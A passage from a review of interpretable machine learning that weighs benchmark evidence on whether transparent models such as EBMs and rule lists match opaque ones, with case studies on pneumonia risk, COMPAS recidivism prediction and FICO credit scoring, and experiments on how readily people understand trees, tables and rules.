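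| Income above $50,000 | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
| Credit card fraud | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

The EBM matches XGBoost on two tasks and beats it on heart disease. The heart disease data set is small, and even logistic regression beats XGBoost on it, as one would expect if a flexible model has too few cases to learn from. These results are weak evidence, though, because they cover only three data sets, chosen for a product's own documentation. When Liyanage and Thayasivam trained EBMs themselves, they got almost the same scores for income and fraud, but 0.887 for heart disease, slightly below the figure for logistic regression. Tuning the settings barely changed the scores, but it cut the training time on the income data from 240 seconds to 26.

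Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested seven kinds of GAM against seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets. After an extensive search for good settings for each model, totalling 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability for tabular data. *GAM(E) CHANGER OR NOT?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by five of the same six researchers, reached the same conclusion. It compared five GAMs with six traditional models, according to a Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary.

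A strict trade-off between accuracy and readability would mean that a more readable model is always less accurate. A few data sets on which a GAM is as accurate as the opaque models are enough to refute that. Opaque models could still be slightly more accurate on average, or much more accurate on a handful of data sets.

Interpretability is also hard to measure. Kruschel and colleagues rated the models' interpretability as well as their accuracy, but *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* calls some of the interpretability ratings counter-intuitive because decision trees scored low.

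### A benchmark of transparent models only

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, by Billa and colleagues, covers many more data sets. It includes 137 regression tasks, in which a model predicts a number, such as a price, and 79 classification tasks, in which it gives a yes-or-no answer. The researchers count 16 methods, nine for regression and seven for classification, but four appear in both groups, so only 12 are distinct. They used half of each data set for training, a quarter for choosing the settings and a quarter for testing, and rotated the parts four times.

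For regression, the researchers report R², the share of the variation in the target that a model accounts for. Always predicting the average gives a score of 0, and perfect prediction gives 1. The EBM ranked first, followed by a group containing symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, an additive neural network called IGANN, and a linear model with added powers and products of the features. Ordinary linear models, decision trees and nearest-neighbour prediction, which copies the outcomes of similar past cases, ranked last. The difference between the EBM and symbolic regression was not statistically significant when the researchers compared scores instead of ranks.

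The order stayed mostly the same in a harder test that left a quarter of the target's range out of the training data. This is like training a model without the most expensive quarter of houses and then using it to price them. The EBM, symbolic regression and IGANN stayed at the top, but decision trees and the linear model with added terms ranked lower than before.

The benchmark measures classification by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that are flagged. The EBM had a slight lead, and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did badly. The other methods' scores overlapped so much that the researchers found no stable order. They also trained a model to predict how hard a data set would be from properties such as its size and linearity. This worked fairly well for regression (R² = 0.64) but poorly for classification (R² =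 0.28). Someone with a new classification task therefore has to try several transparent models, since the benchmark gives little help in choosing one.

GOSDT's optimal trees were much smaller but slightly less accurate than the greedy trees, which had at most six levels. GOSDT also took about 100 times as long to train. Billa and colleagues call this extra time part of an "interpretability tax".

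Billa and colleagues did not measure the gap between transparent and opaque models, because every method they tested counts as interpretable, including nearest-neighbour prediction. They conclude that modern interpretable methods can be competitive in accuracy, but they compared these methods only with each other. If all the methods do badly on a data set, the benchmark cannot show whether the target is mostly random or whether a large neural network might predict it well.

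IGANN's developers had found that it could beat the EBM, especially on small data sets. Billa and colleagues attribute their different result to the earlier study's settings, which did not allow the EBM to use any pairs of features. Settings can also affect whether an opaque model beats a transparent one, so it matters whether the researchers tuned both equally.

### Equivalence within a preset margin

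A good way to test whether two models are about equally accurate is to decide in advance how small a difference would be negligible, then test whether the real difference is smaller. This is better than relying on the lack of a significant difference, which may only mean that the study had too few cases. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, applied this test to models that used answers from 442,067 people in a US telephone health survey to predict whether a person reported ever having had a heart attack.

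They set a margin of 0.005 in AUC (also called AUROC), which allowed the EBM to rank at most five fewer pairs of people in 1,000 correctly than a rival. The nine rivals included logistic regression, a random forest, three boosting programs, a neural network and two tabular foundation models, TabICL and TabPFN v2. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on many tables. It takes past cases as part of its input and predicts new ones without further training.

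With 37 features, the EBM scored 0.8430, compared with 0.8439 for CatBoost, one of the boosting programs, and 0.8440 for TabICL. The EBM met the margin against every rival on this feature set and the four others tested. It scored slightly higher than TabPFN v2 (0.8395), but TabPFN v2 used samples of 10,000 people, whereas TabICL used all 265,240 training cases.

The computing times differed much more. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, TabPFN v2 took 642.5 seconds, and TabICL took 1,153.8 seconds on a graphics processor. Both foundation models therefore took more than 6,000 times as long as the EBM. The researchers used them as published, without trying to speed them up, so a hospital might get faster results.

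All ten models lost about 0.05 AUROC when the researchers removed two of the original 39 features: an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, and a chest scan. People often get such a diagnosis or scan because of the heart attack, so these features reveal the outcome, a problem called target leakage. The loss was about ten times the difference between the best and worst models, so choosing the wrong features could distort the results far more than choosing the wrong type of model.

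Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that transparency "cost nothing measurable", and the evidence for this is strong on their task. But logistic regression scored 0.8405, only 0.0035 below the best model, so complicated models had very little room to improve on it. The study cannot show how an EBM would perform on a task where opaque models do much better than logistic regression.

### Stronger opaque competitors

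Many comparisons use XGBoost or a random forest as the opaque baseline, but these are no longer the most accurate models for tabular data. *TabArena* (2025) is a benchmark that its developers update as new methods appear. In its 2025 results, the tuned neural networks RealMLP and TabM were slightly ahead of the best boosting programs. More recent foundation models have a much larger lead on a leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), which ranks 99 methods on 51 data sets.

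The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91% when two methods are compared on a data set. The foundation model Kumo-Tabular has a rating of 1,957 and wins 95% of its comparisons. CatBoost, tuned and averaged over several versions, has a rating of 1,169 and wins 56%.

Win rates don't measure the size of a win, so the benchmark also reports improvability. For each data set, this is the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given method's. CatBoost's average is 20.6% and Kumo-Tabular's is 4.4%. If the error is one minus the AUC, reducing it by 20.6% would raise a score of 0.900 to about 0.921, a gain four times the margin in the heart attack study. Part of CatBoost's figure comes from the number of competitors, because the best of 99 methods on each data set will sometimes be the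 best by luck.

A transparent model that matches CatBoost may therefore still be less accurate than the best opaque model. The heart attack study only partly avoids this objection. It included TabICL, but even the newer TabICLv2 is only about level with CatBoost on the leaderboard, and the models now at the top were not in the study. However, logistic regression came so close to every competitor in that study that even a much stronger model could probably not have done much better.

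### Where the gap is wide

*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) reports macro F1 scores for transparent and opaque models on seven data sets. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The table shows the better of two transparent models (a decision tree and logistic regression), the best of three opaque models (XGBoost, a random forest and a neural network), and the paper's own model, XNNTab.

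| Data set | Best transparent | Best opaque | Gap | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.716 | 0.015 | 0.700 |
| Customers leaving a bank | 0.735 | 0.751 | 0.016 | 0.752 |
| Income | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.028 | 0.795 |
| Spam e-mail | 0.921 | 0.957 | 0.036 | 0.948 |
| Car ratings | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.042 | 0.955 |
| Forest cover type | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.098 | 0.878 |
| Hand gestures | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.190 | 0.634 |

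The average gap of 0.061 is misleading because five of the seven gaps are 0.042 or less and the other two are much larger. A company that relied on the average would overestimate the gap for credit risk and greatly underestimate it for gestures.

The kind of transparent model also matters. On car ratings, logistic regression scores 0.358 and the decision tree 0.932. Elhadri and colleagues did not include an EBM, which might have narrowed some of the gaps. On the income data, their decision tree is 0.028 behind XGBoost. The EBM matches XGBoost on that data in InterpretML's figures, although these use a different measure. Some of the decision trees may also be hard to understand, even though they are classed as transparent. The forest data has 581,012 cases, and a tree that scores 0.844 on it may have far too many leaves for anyone to read.

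XNNTab seems to close most of the gap while remaining interpretable. It uses a sparse autoencoder to break down the activity of an ordinary neural network's last hidden layer into a larger set of features, only some of which are active for a given case. The final prediction is a weighted sum of these features. To give each feature a meaning, XNNTab collects the training cases that activate it most strongly and searches for a short rule that describes them.

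The weighted sum is easy to follow, but the rules only partly describe the features in it. One feature in the income model has a rule about women aged 18 or younger who work at most 24 hours a week. The rule covers 236 of the 978 cases that strongly activate the feature, and it doesn't explain what in the neural network activates the feature in the other 742. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are post-hoc and not always complete. A single prediction can also involve many features, with averages ranging from about three for spam to 115 for forest cover.

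XNNTab's scores are within 0.01 of those of the neural network it is built on, as expected if that network still does most of the computation. XNNTab is better described as an opaque model with partial labels than as a transparent one, so its scores don't show that a transparent model can be as accurate as a neural network.

### Tables, images and text

Most of the evidence that transparent models can match opaque ones in accuracy comes from tables with meaningful columns. In a table of loan applicants, the column for debts means the same thing in every row, and someone recorded it because they thought it was relevant. People have therefore done much of the work of finding useful features before any model is trained. A curve for debts can then capture a real pattern, and a clerk can understand a question about debts.

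A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, none of which has a stable meaning. The red value in the top left corner may come from sky in one photograph and fur in another. If the photographer moves slightly, a cat's ear appears in different pixels. An EBM could learn a curve for each number, but the curves would mean nothing to a reader and would hardly help to recognise a cat. Adding terms for pairs of numbers, of which there are more than 11 billion, would not help much either, because an ear is a pattern across hundreds of pixels. GAMs handle such interactions among many features badly.

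Counting the words in each text produces a table that a transparent model can use. But the counts don't record word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are identical in the table. This may not matter much for sorting e-mails by topic, but it does for working out who did what to whom.

Two of the data sets in the table above come from text or images that people converted into columns. The spam data describes each e-mail by 57 numbers, mainly the frequencies of certain words and characters and the lengths of runs of capital letters. Logistic regression scores 0.921 on it, 0.036 below XGBoost. The gesture data comes from videos of people talking with their hands, and its 32 columns record movements of the hands and wrists. A decision tree scores 0.190 below XGBoost on this data. Each speed or acceleration is meaningful on its own, but a gesture combines many of them. The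 comparisons don't include networks trained on the original e-mails or videos, so they don't measure how much accuracy is lost in the conversion itself.

The choice of features matters in other fields too. In a study of 65 laboratory tests for toxic chemicals, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) used seven ways of turning a molecule into features. The same algorithm may produce a readable model with one set of features and an unreadable one with another.

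Concept bottleneck models try to create meaningful columns for images automatically. A neural network takes a photograph of a bird and estimates whether named concepts are present, such as a red spot on the crown or a white back. A simple model, such as a weighted sum, then predicts the species from those estimates alone. This second step is as readable as a model for loan applicants. A birdwatcher can correct a wrong concept and see how the prediction changes.

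The accuracy of such a model is limited by its list of concepts. Bill length is one of the main ways to tell downy and hairy woodpeckers apart, because the two species look very similar. If the list doesn't include the bill, the second step can't reliably distinguish them, even though the difference is visible in the photograph. Developers can add more concepts, but then someone has to label them in the training images, and the reader has more to take in. Developers can also train both steps together to improve the final prediction. The score for "white back" may then start to carry information about the bill, which makes the model more accurate but the concept's name less accurate. The first step is an opaque network either way, so the weighted sum shows how the model uses the concept "red spot" but not what in the photograph produced the score for it.

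## Case reports from medicine, criminal justice and credit

A model can score well on held-back data and still be dangerous, because that data shares any peculiarities of the data the model learned from. People sometimes find such problems by reading the model. Three well-known cases, on pneumonia, criminal reoffending and consumer credit, compare readable models with alternatives in areas where mistakes can do serious harm.

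### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one data set, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the researchers considered the networks too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression.

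*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in which one method produced readable rules, including one that gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher, but a hospital that relied on the rule would have sent them home.

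Testing the model on held-back patients could not have exposed its error of rating asthmatics as low risk. The asthmatics among those patients had also received intensive care, so the model's low-risk predictions for them were correct. Fixing the error could even have reduced the model's test score. The doctors needed to know who would be in danger without treatment, but the data recorded who died after receiving it.

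The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern about asthma. They knew how to fix that, for example by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women had also received unusually intensive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but as one negative weight, which the researchers could change to zero or a positive number.

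Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used another of the project's data sets to train a generalized additive model with surfaces for pairs of features, the same type of model as the EBM. The data set covers 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom died, and has 46 features from medical histories, examinations, laboratory tests and X-rays. The researchers also tried to predict which patients of a large hospital would return within 30 days of leaving. The table gives the AUC on patients held back from training.

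| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost, a boosting method | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

On the pneumonia data, the additive model with pairs had an AUC 0.012 higher than the random forest and 0.014 higher than logistic regression. Much of its lead over logistic regression came from how the two models handled numerical features. For logistic regression, medical experts had divided each of these features into ranges, such as ages 18 to 39 and 40 to 54. When the additive model used the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01. The table doesn't include a neural network, but the networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this data set. The additive model therefore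 roughly matched the opaque models that the project had rejected.

It also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, but this time the pattern had its own graph. Caruana and colleagues write that an expert can delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't shift the average risk score. But an expert who redraws the graph has to decide how high the curve should be, because too few asthmatics went without intensive care for the data to show it.

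Deleting one graph may not remove the whole problem either. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. Researchers on the original project had not noticed either pattern. The graphs also revealed that heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients, apparently because zero stood for "normal" or "not measured". Nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so the curve in that range was meaningless.

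The case is good evidence that reading a model can reveal errors that don't show up in its test score. It is weaker evidence that nobody could have found the asthma error in a neural network, because a researcher could have changed "no asthma" to "asthma" in each patient's record and watched the predicted risk fall. Repeating this for all 46 features would have been easy, but a network can also combine two or more features, and there are 1,035 pairs alone. The additive model consists of 46 curves and 10 surfaces, so a doctor who has looked at all 56 graphs knows there is nothing else to check.

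This advantage fades as the model grows. The model for hospital readmission has 3,956 features and 4,456 graphs. For each of three patients, Caruana and colleagues showed only the six graphs that added most to the predicted risk. One patient had a 93% predicted chance of being readmitted, mainly because of many recent hospital stays. A doctor can check this explanation, but a dangerous pattern could still go unnoticed in a graph that nobody opens. In a 2017 talk, Caruana said that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before anyone uses it. Probably nobody could do that for 4,456 graphs.

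### Predicting reoffending with three rules

Many US courts use COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates, on a scale from 1 to 10, how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* reports that its input comes from 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to prison and how many of his friends take illegal drugs. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that COMPAS has assessed more than a million offenders since 1998. Its owner, Equivant, keeps the formula secret, which makes COMPAS a black box whether or not the formula is also too complicated to understand.

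Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, examined whether a readable model could replace COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending. Their program, CORELS, takes a given set of candidate conditions and finds a rule list with the best possible score, which penalizes both training errors and the number of rules. GOSDT does the same for decision trees.

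They used records from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had compiled. Of 6,907 people, 46% faced a new criminal charge within two years. Angelino and colleagues trained and tested CORELS ten times on different parts of the data. In seven of the ten rounds, it found this list or an equivalent one:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new crime.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new crime.
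3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new crime.
4. Otherwise, predict no new crime.

In the other three rounds, the list had one more rule, for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences.

CORELS's rule lists were right for 66.5% of the test cases on average, and COMPAS for 66.0%, counting scores of 5 or more as predictions of a new crime. The accuracy of each varied by almost two points from round to round, so the half-point difference is negligible. Eight other methods, including random forests and boosting, were not significantly better or worse. Most of them ran with default settings, so tuning might have helped them a little. CORELS had an advantage over COMPAS because it learned from records of the same county as the test cases.

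Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a linear classifier with only two features, age and number of prior convictions, performed almost as well as COMPAS. People recruited online, most of whom had little or no experience of criminal justice, also did about as well when given short descriptions of defendants. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with people and got similar results.

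| Method | Angelino and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict no new crime | 54% | 52% |
| People told after each guess if they were right | Not tested | 64% |
| COMPAS | 66.0% | 65% |
| CORELS rule list | 66.5% | Not tested |
| Logistic regression | No significant difference | 68% |

Every method in the table except always predicting no new crime is right about two times in three, which suggests that the available records set a low limit on accuracy. Suppose that 60% of the people with a certain age and criminal record reoffend. The best prediction for all of them is "yes", and it is right 60% of the time. A more complicated model can't do better unless it has information that separates those who will reoffend from those who won't. When the limit is low, even a very simple model can be about as good as any other. The case therefore shows little about tasks where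 an excellent model could be right 99% of the time.

Better information can make a simple model more accurate without making it opaque. Lin and colleagues also studied offenders in other states, for whom they had ten further facts about matters such as employment and drug use. With these facts, their logistic regression ranked offenders by risk more accurately. In one state, where 9% returned to prison, the half of the offenders it rated as riskiest included 80% of those who returned, compared with 58% for the half chosen by people.

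The extra facts hardly changed the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, because when so few people return to prison, the best prediction is "no" for almost everyone. Accuracy figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare. When Lin and colleagues looked only at violent crime in the Broward County data, always predicting "no" was right 89% of the time, the same as COMPAS. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a review of recidivism models, reports a typical accuracy of 0.81, which does not necessarily contradict the low ceiling. Its typical AUC of 0.74 is more informative. The review also found that logistic regression and more complex models such as random forests performed similarly.

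A transparent model is not necessarily fair. *Algorithmic fairness* recounts ProPublica's finding that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated Black defendants as higher-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Angelino and colleagues found a similar disparity in their own rule lists, although the lists don't mention race. They note that Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Anyone who reads the rules can see how they use age and past crimes, but people may still disagree about whether courts should use them this way.

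### Explaining why an applicant was refused credit

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected credit applicants to the specific reasons for the decision. To give those reasons honestly, a lender has to know why its model rejected the applicant. The applicant can then correct a mistake in their file, work on whatever counted against them, or challenge a decision that looks discriminatory.

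In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO challenged researchers to build an explainable model of the risk that a borrower will default. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes the task. FICO supplied data with 23 features and about equal numbers of good and bad borrowers. It asked for explanations of the model as a whole and of single predictions. For several features, the predicted risk also had to move in only one direction as the feature's value increased, so that more missed payments, for example, would never lower an applicant's predicted risk.

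FICO did not insist on a transparent model, but Chen and colleagues, a team led from Duke University that included Rudin, built one anyway. They divided the 23 features into ten groups by subject, such as late payments. Each group works as a small model with its own estimate of the risk, and a weighted sum of the ten estimates gives the final probability. One group has a single feature, the "external risk estimate", for which an applicant gets the following points:

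| External risk estimate | Points towards default |
|---|---|
| 63 or less | +1.799 |
| 64–70 | +1.017 |
| 71–75 | +0.269 |
| 76–80 | −0.326 |
| 81 or more | −1.094 |

The points fall at every step because the program sets several thresholds and adds points for each one the applicant is below, and these points can't be negative. A higher value can therefore never increase the risk. But judging by its name, this feature is itself a risk score from somewhere else. If so, a clerk can see exactly how the model uses the score without knowing how it was calculated.

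Chen and colleagues report that, averaged over five random splits of the data, their model was as accurate as the other machine-learning methods they tried, including neural networks. They present the comparison in a chart without stating the figures, so it is hard to tell whether there was a small difference. They had expected a close result because, in their experience, most algorithms perform almost equally well when every feature is already meaningful.

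The model can also list the main reasons for a decision. For one applicant with a 95.2% risk, it lists four. Two concern late payments, and the other two are that the average age of her accounts is 48 months or less and that it is 69 months or less. The 69-month reason follows from the 48-month one, so only three of the four are distinct. The list is computed exactly, but someone still has to turn it into a sensible letter.

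The team's software also looks for simple patterns in the model's predictions. It searches for the fewest conditions that fit the applicant and exclude every past case with the opposite prediction. For example, it found that the model predicted a high risk for all 700 people in the data with an external risk estimate below 63 and a "net fraction revolving burden" above 73. Chen and colleagues call the result a summary because it describes the predictions without showing how the model calculated them. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), a later paper on the same data, explains that such a pattern is guaranteed to hold only for previous cases. A new applicant who meets both conditions could receive a different prediction.

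Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Explanations* that a reason for refusing a loan is useful only if the applicant understands the features in it. Few applicants will know, for example, what a net fraction revolving burden is. Working with data on phone customers and smokers, they had people rate how understandable each feature was. They then picked the ten most predictive features and kept the five that people found easiest to understand. They report that accuracy remained high, but they have not yet tested whether users find the resulting explanations better.

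### Why three cases are not enough

Three cases can't show how often a readable model will do as well as an opaque one, and these three probably favour readable models more than most would. All of them use tables with meaningful columns. In the pneumonia and reoffending cases, logistic regression was already close to the best model, so a more complicated model had little room to improve on it.

The researchers who reported these cases also had an interest in the result. Caruana and Lou had helped to develop the kind of additive model they tested, and Rudin is an author of both the CORELS paper and the credit paper. Their results may be sound, but a researcher who tries to match a black box's accuracy and fails has less reason to publish.

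All three papers test their readable models on past records, and none measures what happens when people use them to make decisions. Angelino and colleagues offer their rule lists as illustrations, not as tools for courts to adopt. Finding out whether patients, defendants or borrowers would be better off would require a trial. COMPAS is the only model in these cases with a long record of use, and *Algorithmic fairness* reports that judges and parole boards have relied increasingly on such scores over the past decade.

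### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use transparent models instead of opaque models with post-hoc explanations. Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide on loans and a small decision tree to explain the decisions. If the tree always gives the same answer as the network, the bank doesn't need the network. Where they differ, the explanation is wrong. A tree with 95% fidelity contradicts the network's decision for one applicant in twenty.

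An explanation that gives the same prediction as the model can still be misleading. Chen and colleagues note that it may reach that prediction for different reasons, or give true reasons but leave out important ones. They also object to reasons that apply to one person and not another, as when a bank rejects one applicant for having too many accounts but accepts another with just as many. This last objection also applies to their own model, in which two applicants can have the same external risk estimate and get different decisions because they differ in other ways. Any short list of reasons has this problem, whatever model it comes from.

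Rudin's conclusion also depends on a transparent model being about as accurate as the opaque one. If one exists, the bank loses little accuracy by switching and gains an exact explanation. Otherwise, her argument establishes that explanations of the opaque model are imperfect, but not that the bank or hospital should give it up. If a network misdiagnoses 5% of patients and the best transparent model misdiagnoses 9%, switching means 40 more wrong diagnoses per thousand patients, which someone has to weigh against the better explanations.

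### Replies to Rudin

The Duke team expected a transparent model to succeed because FICO's features were already meaningful. This condition is hardest to meet for perception tasks, such as finding tumours in scans, because pixels are not meaningful features. A hospital may then have to choose between an opaque model and a transparent one that is much less accurate.

Transparent models can also take more expert work. Chen and colleagues needed to know enough about credit to sort the features into groups, and the doctors in the pneumonia project put considerable effort into dividing up the numerical features. Software now does some of this work. It fits the curves in an additive model, and CORELS generally took no more than about ten minutes to prove that its rule list was the best. Experts still have to read the finished model, because software can't identify which curves are medically wrong.

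Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, suggest building expert knowledge into the model from the start. Experts write down rules, and training steers a neural network towards obeying them. This could have prevented the asthma error, but only if a doctor had thought of asthma beforehand, and the rest of the network would still be opaque.

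Companies may object that a transparent model gives away their trade secrets. Chen and colleagues concede that FICO might prefer a "secret sauce", and that creating a transparent model is not usually desirable for a business. They suspected that their entry served FICO's customers more than FICO. But a lender can use a transparent model without publishing it, so that its staff and a regulator can inspect the model but competitors cannot. Secrecy is harder to keep if the model is as short as the CORELS list, because an outsider could probably work out the rules from a modest number of decisions. The company would then lose its secret, while most of the benefit of transparency would go to the people it makes decisions about.

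Another reply is that an explanation may not have to reproduce the whole model. An applicant who has been refused a loan may only want to know what would have changed the decision. The bank can lower the debts in her application, run it through the network again and tell her that she would have been accepted with £3,000 less debt. This explanation is exactly true of the network, but it can't replace the network because it covers only one applicant, so Rudin's argument doesn't apply to it. Its use is limited, though, because it doesn't show whether the network treats debt sensibly. A regulator who wanted to know whether the network had learned something like the asthma rule would have to ask many more questions.

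## Model size and experiments on what people can follow

The hospital readmission model that Caruana and colleagues built is of a transparent type, but few doctors would read all 4,456 of its graphs. Grouping models by size accounts for this difficulty. A person can read all of a small model but needs a summary of a medium-sized one, such as a ranking of its features or a small surrogate model. People can study a very large model only in parts or case by case.

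The boundaries between these groups are loose, partly because researchers count size differently for each type of model. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) list the number of leaves as a measure of size for trees, conditions for rule sets and connections for neural networks. Reading ten leaves takes a different amount of effort from reading ten connections, so size works best for comparing models of the same type.

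### One path or the whole tree

In a full binary tree, every question has two answers and every path from the top to a leaf has the same number of questions, called the depth. Each extra level doubles the number of leaves but adds only one question to each path.

| Depth | Leaves | Questions in the whole tree | Questions for one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 4,095 | 12 |

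If a reader needs five seconds per question, following one case takes 15 seconds in the small tree and a minute in the large one. Reading every question once takes 35 seconds in the small tree and almost six hours in the large one, by which time the reader will have forgotten most of it. Real trees are rarely full, since a tree trained on 1,000 cases needs at most 1,000 leaves, but the path usually still grows much more slowly than the tree.

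Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, point out that a shallow decision tree can answer several kinds of question. The whole tree shows how the model works in general, a highlighted path explains one decision, and an alternative path shows what would have changed it. An opaque model needs a separate technique for each of these. As a tree grows, the general view is the first to become hard to follow. In a tree with 4,096 leaves, a loan applicant can still check the 12 questions that led to her refusal, but a regulator who wants to know whether the tree treats applicants sensibly has to consider all the leaves.

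The psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory is a poor guide to how small a model should be, because an item can be a whole group of things. The letters BBCNHSVAT are nine items to someone who doesn't recognise the abbreviations and three to someone who does. A reader also usually has the model on a page or screen and doesn't have to memorise it. Finding out which kinds of size slow people down requires experiments.

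### What makes a small tree hard to use

Piltaver and colleagues asked 69 data-mining experts, other computer specialists and students up to 98 questions about decision trees with 3 to 11 leaves. Respondents used the trees to classify a case, explain a classification, check whether a tree agreed with a known rule, or discover something about unusual cases. The researchers recorded the time and accuracy of each answer and asked how difficult each question was.

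The depth of the leaf people had to reach mattered most. In the classification task, greater depth significantly increased the time people took in 13 of 18 comparisons and the difficulty they reported in 16. It didn't increase mistakes, probably because the task was so easy that the few mistakes people made were slips. The number of leaves had a weaker effect, mainly on harder questions. But the number of leaves mattered almost as much as depth when people had to check a rule or make a discovery, since those tasks require looking at more of the tree.

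Piltaver and colleagues also asked people how easy each of 11 trees was to understand as a whole. The number of leaves had a correlation of 0.97 with the average difficulty rating, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Tree depth had a correlation of only 0.57. Counting leaves is therefore a good way to compare small trees. But on average, respondents didn't rate any of the 11 as difficult, so the result is weak evidence about trees with hundreds of leaves.

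The way a tree is drawn can matter as much as its size. In another task, respondents compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 meant that the second was much easier to understand than the first. On average, they rated a tree with four leaves 1.92 points easier to understand than one with ten, a coloured diagram 2.31 points easier than a plain-text version of the same tree, and a tree with meaningful feature and class names 1.54 points easier than one with random names. Redrawing a ten-leaf tree might therefore help readers more than cutting it to four leaves, which would also reduce its accuracy.

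Experience matters too. In the classification task, experts were right 99% of the time, and students made about three times as many mistakes. In the discovery task, experts were right 89% of the time and students 64%. Piltaver and colleagues warn that experiments with students alone could give biased results. Their own sample could also be biased, since even the least experienced respondents worked in or studied computing, and a loan applicant might struggle with a tree that all of them found easy.

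Counting a decision tree's leaves also ignores whether the reader knows what the questions in the tree mean. Rossberg and colleagues measure this with a questionnaire of eight or nine items per feature, each rated on a five-point scale. The items cover how well people understand the feature and how it is measured, and how they think it relates to the outcome. People rate their own understanding, so a familiar word with an unfamiliar technical meaning could get a misleadingly good score.

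### Tables, trees and rules

Two models that make identical predictions can still differ in how easy they are to use, because one is a tree and the other a table. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues compared decision tables, binary decision trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with an outcome for each, so that exactly one entry fits any case. An oblique rule has conditions that combine several features, as in "twice the debts minus the savings exceeds £5,000".

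Huysmans and colleagues compared how well people could use decision tables and other model formats. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were business students who had never used any of the formats. They classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. People using decision tables gave significantly more accurate answers, responded faster and were more confident. Most also said tables were the easiest to use.

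This is surprising if one thinks of trees as the standard example of a readable model, as in DARPA's chart. Business students may be more used to tables. The tables' advantage may also depend on size. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations, and a table that can't merge many of them becomes too long to scan.

Allahyari and Lavesson surveyed 50 students and found that decision trees were easier to understand than rules, as Piltaver and colleagues report. In an experiment cited by Lage and colleagues, Lakkaraju and colleagues found that people described a model's behaviour faster and more accurately from a decision set than from a rule list. Each rule in a decision set stands on its own, whereas a reader of a rule list must rule out the first four rules before using the fifth.

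### Long explanations and new concepts

A model can grow by having more rules, longer rules, or more concepts that the reader has to learn. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied these separately to find out which burdens readers most. They recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments, and analysed the answers of 367. Most of the others had failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already use this kind of explanation.

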